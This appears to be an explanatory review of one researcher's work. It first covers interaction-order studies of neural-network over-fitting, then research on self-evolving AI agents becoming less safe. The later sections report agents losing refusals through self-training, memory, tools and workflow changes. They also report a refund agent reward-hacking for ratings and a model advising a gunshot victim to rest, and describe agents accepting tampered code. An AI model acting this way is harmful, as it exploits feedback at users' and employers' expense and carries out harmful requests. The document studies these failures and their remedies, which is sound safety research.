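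The explanation of the first phase is looser. They describe the network as removing its random initial interactions and moving towards the best solution for high noise, but they give no equation for how it gets there or how long this takes.

The researchers also gave random labels to 1% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5% in a dataset of bird photographs to strengthen over-fitting, which probably made the second phase more visible. The same phases appeared on the three datasets without added label noise, so wrong labels cannot fully explain them.

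### Does high order mean over-fitting?

A network could learn complex interactions last without these being over-fitted, so this link needs its own evidence. In the 2023 paper, Ren and colleagues compared each interaction's average effect on training inputs with its average effect on test inputs. Their similarity score is 1 when the two sets of effects are identical:

| Dataset | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 7 | Order 9 |
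|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Television | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

The decline is clear, but noise may account for some of it. If high-order interactions fluctuate more, their averages over two samples will also differ more, whether or not the network has overfitted.

Zhang and colleagues got more direct evidence by mislabelling 0.17% of the training examples and comparing 100 of these with 100 ordinary ones. The networks used interactions of much higher order for the mislabelled examples. A network can hardly learn an arbitrary wrong label without memorising it, so this is good evidence that memorising involves complex interactions. But not every complex interaction is necessarily memorised. Zhang and colleagues note that test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, while the network learns useful and over-fitted features together.

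The group's papers from 2025 keep the rule that high-order interactions generalise worse, but they qualify it in different ways. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, by Lei Cheng and colleagues including Ren, proposes that generalisable interactions become steadily rarer as the order rises, whereas non-generalisable ones are most common at medium orders. To test this, they added noise to the weights of trained networks or altered the inputs with adversarial attacks, and found that the interactions that appeared were mostly of medium order. They also counted as non-generalisable any interactions that appeared after the loss gap began to widen, which is questionable if networks are still learning useful features at that point. They say that their result describes a general trend and cannot classify individual interactions.

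Ren was not an author of the other two papers from that year. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that complex interactions with opposing effects appear on only some training examples, which they call confusing samples. Two networks with similar accuracy could have entirely different confusing samples, depending mostly on the random weights in their lower layers. Over-fitting in this sense depends on the network as well as on the difficulty of the example.

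*Technical Report: Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* (He, Zhang et al., 2025) divides training into three phases instead of two. After the initial clean-up, the network learns increasingly complex interactions that still reduce the test loss, but by smaller and smaller amounts. In the third phase, most new interactions fail to generalise. The three-phase account fits the rising test accuracy better than the original, which placed the start of over-fitting shortly after the second phase began.

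He and colleagues also introduced a way to test single interactions by training a second network on the test data. An interaction counts as generalisable if it is salient in that network too and pushes the output in the same direction. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses a similar test and reports that over 70% of the total effect of order-1 interactions is generalisable, compared with 32.75% at order 6. It also reports that 42.7% of the positive effect is generalisable, but only 31.6% of the negative effect. High order is therefore a warning sign of over-fitting, but removing all complex interactions would also remove some that work on new data, and would leave some simple ones that don't.

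In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and Junpeng Zhang propose tracking the order of interactions on each training example and using the warning sign to decide when to stop training or which examples to remove. They did not test this, and the computing time would be a problem. They needed 35 to 40 seconds per input to compute all interactions among ten parts, so checking CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images one at a time would take about three weeks per epoch.

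## 2025–2026: how self-evolving agents become less safe

In 2025, during the internship at Shanghai AI Lab, Ren moved from explaining networks to testing how language models and agents behave. They worked on training SafeWork-R1, a series of reasoning models released in July 2025, to reason efficiently and safely. They were also a core contributor to AgentDoG, a guardrail framework for diagnosing safety and security problems in agents. Ren and fourteen other equal first authors wrote a survey of self-evolving agents, which change their own model, memory, tools or workflow based on experience.

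Ren's best-known work from this period is *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, September 2025), which reported that agents became less safe through all four kinds of change. Shuai Shao and Ren were equal first authors, and Ren led the project. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2026.

### What counts as misevolution

Misevolution is self-evolution that departs from its designers' intentions and leads to undesirable or harmful behaviour. Shao and colleagues write the agent as θ, which stands for its model, memory, tools and workflow together. After task i, the agent has a record τᵢ of what it did and some feedback rᵢ, and an update rule f produces the next version:

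θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ).

Designers choose f to maximise the sum of u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over all tasks, where u usually measures performance. If u has no safety term, this goal does not prevent an update that improves performance but weakens refusals.

Misevolution develops over time and needs no attacker, unlike a jailbreak, in which an attacker crafts a prompt that makes a fixed model misbehave. It also differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code misbehaves in unrelated areas. Researchers choose the bad examples in that case, whereas a self-evolving agent produces its own experience from ordinary tasks. One of the study's tool tests doesn't fit this distinction, because it uses software in which someone has hidden harmful code.

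The table gives the main results for three of the routes. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests the agent declines, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out. The tool tests have no "before" figure.

| Route and agent | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Absolute-Zero, 7B base | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory: SE-Agent | Refusal rate | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
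| Memory: SE-Agent | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Refusal rate | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: AFlow | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

### Self-training

In Absolute-Zero, a single model invents and solves coding problems, and running the code shows whether the solutions are correct. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points in all four. The two coding models refused about 32% of requests for malicious software before self-training, and 0.6% and 5.0% afterward.

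The researchers looked through the self-generated problems and solutions and found nothing harmful. They then trained one starting model to imitate the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall to 63.5% under reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure is the main cause. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, but it shows that harmless data can damage safety under two quite different training methods.

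Two of the four starting models were base models, which are trained to predict text but have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so "loss of alignment" describes their change poorly. This objection doesn't apply to SEAgent, a computer-use agent whose starting model had already gone through preference training. SEAgent practises on tasks of increasing difficulty, and its rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on 140 test tasks. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), this is the only screen-based case, and the rest of the evidence is limited to text and code.

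Some of SEAgent's increase may come from greater skill, because the evolved agent also completed far more harmless tasks (40.5% compared with 13.0% in one code editor). But its unsafe intentions also increased, and it began carrying out requests it had previously refused, such as putting a horrific picture into a video to frighten people on social media.

As a remedy, the researchers further trained one Absolute-Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety. This restored 13 of the 18 safe answers that the model had lost on HarmBench. The training required outside data and human supervision, which self-evolution is supposed to make unnecessary.

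*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later preprint with Ren as joint first author, also found that training can make models less safe. The team trained base models on about 20,000 maths problems with long written-out reasoning. The stronger models also improved at coding and science, but they became more likely to answer harmful requests, and their reasoning justified this with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The drop in safety was much larger when the training data included the full reasoning than when it contained only the final solutions, so the maths content alone can't explain it.

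### Memory

SE-Agent, a different system from SEAgent, is a coding agent that summarises what worked on earlier problems and keeps these lessons as a memory in its prompt. Shao and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed, for three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems and then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It had refused 159 of them without the memory, but with the memory it refused 87, carried out 33 and wrote code that fell short of the request for the other 40.

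However, the comparison changed the prompt as well as the memory. The "before" prompt was one line long, while the "after" prompt was much longer and also told the agent to learn from past successes. Either difference might weaken refusals. The study's set-up affected refusals even before any evolution, when Qwen2.5-72B refused 46.3% of these requests in one experiment and 36.3% in another.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompt length alone could explain the effect in other agents. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, they replaced the remembered experience with an equal length of extra system instructions. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% at the start, 51% with experience and 38% with the longer instructions. Four other models showed the same pattern. Length alone therefore explains little of the effect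 in those agents, but the control can't separate the influence of the particular lessons from that of seeing successful examples of any kind.

The remedy for SE-Agent was to remind it that memories are for reference only and that it must decide for itself. The reminder restored a little over a quarter of the lost refusals, and the agent solved 60% of the 50 software problems with or without it.

### The refund agent

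Memory can also teach an agent to chase good ratings at the expense of its users or its employer, which Shao and colleagues call deployment-time reward hacking. Their simulated customer-service agent shows how this can develop:

1. A simulated customer describes a problem or asks about a policy.
2. The agent sees how often each action, such as a refund or an explanation, has succeeded before, along with examples of past successes and failures. It then picks an action.
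3. A simulated evaluator scores the reply, and the score goes into the agent's memory.
4. The next customer arrives.

The researchers ran this for 100 rounds and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed safe for the first 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. In a hand-written version of the scenario, a customer asked Gemini 2.5 Pro about the exchange policy, and the model refunded the customer's latest order, citing a 99.5% success rate for refunds and only 2% for explanations.

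The collapse comes from one simulated run, so its timing may not be typical. What the agent learns also depends on how the evaluator scores refunds, which readers can't check. The evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix seems to belong to another scenario, since it tells a simulated customer to reward a salesperson only for lying about a drone.

For a broader test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a ready-made memory. In one run, seven models gave unsafe responses in 68% of cases on average, ranging from 14 of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the memories, they gave no unsafe responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the responses, but human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 cases for any model.

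The design of the cases is a more serious limitation. Each one defines success as a high satisfaction score and supplies a record that favours the wrong action. In the record for a medical case, advice to go to the emergency room had a 1% success rate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply. The cases show that capable models will follow a misleading record, but not how often ordinary use would produce one. The reminder that memories are only for reference reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

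### Tools

The tests of self-made tools follow the design of Alita, an agent Ren helped develop that writes and saves its own tools. In each of 25 cases, the agent first did a harmless task, during which it could write a tool, and then a similar task with a hidden risk. For example, a tool for unpacking archives may work well on ordinary archives but let a malicious one write files outside the intended folder.

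Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of the cases on average. The worst, GPT-4o, did so in 76%, though Shao and colleagues give "over 76%" as the overall figure in their introduction. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the saved tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from evolution, because an agent that wrote new code for the second task might well introduce the same weaknesses. One of five additional hand-made cases shows the harm of reuse more clearly. An agent wrote a tool that found names and phone numbers in customer data, then used it to anonymise medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

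The proposed remedy, which the researchers did not test, is to scan every new tool for known weaknesses and have another model check it again before each reuse.

They also tested whether a safety instruction helps agents reject harmful code from outside. They hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 tampered versions, and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of them, and two models refused only one each. When the models were told to assess safety before proceeding, refusals rose to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This suggests that the models could recognise much of the harmful code once they looked for it. The instruction might also make agents refuse clean projects, which these figures don't measure.

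### Workflow

AFlow searches for the arrangement of steps that scores best on a set of programming problems. It started with a single answer from Qwen2.5-72B and, after 20 rounds, settled on generating three independent answers and then choosing among them. Accuracy on the programming problems rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, while refusals of malicious requests nearly disappeared.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to the selection step, which tends to pick the most detailed answer. When the three attempts were programs for sending spam, it picked the one that implemented the attack most fully. The other two only simulated contacting the attacker's server.

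A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that choosing among three attempts could account for much of the drop. Suppose the model refuses 36.3% of requests and the choosing step always picks an answer over a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. If the attempts are independent, this happens 0.363³ of the time, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because three attempts by one model at the same request aren't really independent. But an agent could become much less safe in this way without learning anything harmful.

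Adding an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe solutions restored about a quarter of the lost refusals. But designers can add such an instruction only once they know which step causes the problem, and an evolving workflow may keep changing its steps.

### Results on newer models

The models in these tests are now out of date, but later studies found similar problems in newer ones. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the 40 memory cases and both tool tests on 11 models. Their study came from the same lab as the original and shared several authors with it, so it was not an independent replication.

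Averaged over all models and cases, the unsafe rate was 12.5% without memory, 66% with it and 53% with a prompt-based remedy. Ten of the models responded unsafely in at least nine of the ten service cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of the 40 cases. Memory was not always the cause, since the same ten models gave unsafe responses in 40–80% of the sales cases without it, whereas the 2025 study had found no unsafe responses there.

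In the tool tests, the models reused their own tools unsafely in 24–56% of cases and accepted 82–95% of tampered projects. Liu and colleagues report both rates as zero before evolution, which is true by definition because they count only harm from saved tools or outside code. A security reminder cut Gemini 3 Pro's acceptance of tampered projects from 95% to 3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86% to 3%. It made almost no difference for Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS-36B, which still accepted nearly 90%.

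The same team let agents modify themselves for 48 hours while the agents used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The team concluded that, unlike in the other tests, self-modification may not have made the agents less safe.

The best independent support comes from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents remembered only harmless tasks. They tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, and the attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. The increases were much smaller than in the refund cases, perhaps because nobody had selected the memories to mislead. The researchers attribute the rise to experience of completed tasks, which teaches agents how to act but gives them no practice in refusing.

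Greater competence explains part of the increase. In household tasks, 18–39% of the newly unsafe responses occurred mainly because the memory had corrected the agent's output format, which let it finish tasks it had previously failed. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise the original study for not tying failures to particular changes in the agent. They ran an evolving and a non-evolving agent on the same tasks and used a language model to judge whether an earlier update had caused a later failure. They found such failures in all three models they tested, whether the agent had changed its instructions, its memory or its tools. Because they searched for tasks on which only the evolving agent failed, their results don't show how common these failures are.

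In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (August 2026), Mao, Zhao and colleagues studied how skills, the written procedures that an agent saves for reuse, can carry harm from one task to another. They tested 21 combinations of four agents and several methods of learning skills, alternating malicious tasks with harmless ones. They then erased everything except the saved skills and set three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final harmless tasks. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. Because an attacker supplied the malicious tasks, this experiment is further from the original idea of misevolution than Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

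Their remedy, SafeEvolve, worked better than most of the 2025 reminders. When an agent writes a skill, one component marks unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. When the agent later looks for a skill, SafeEvolve ranks the candidates by usefulness and risk. It also retires skills that keep leading to harm. SafeEvolve reduced harm in the final tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%, but made the agent somewhat less useful there. A variant designed to limit this loss kept usefulness within 1.3 points and still cut harm by 16 points.

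Mao and colleagues stopped the agents' learning before the final tasks, so they did not test whether the harm would return if learning resumed. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last as an agent keeps evolving, or on how to repair everything an agent has derived from a bad update.
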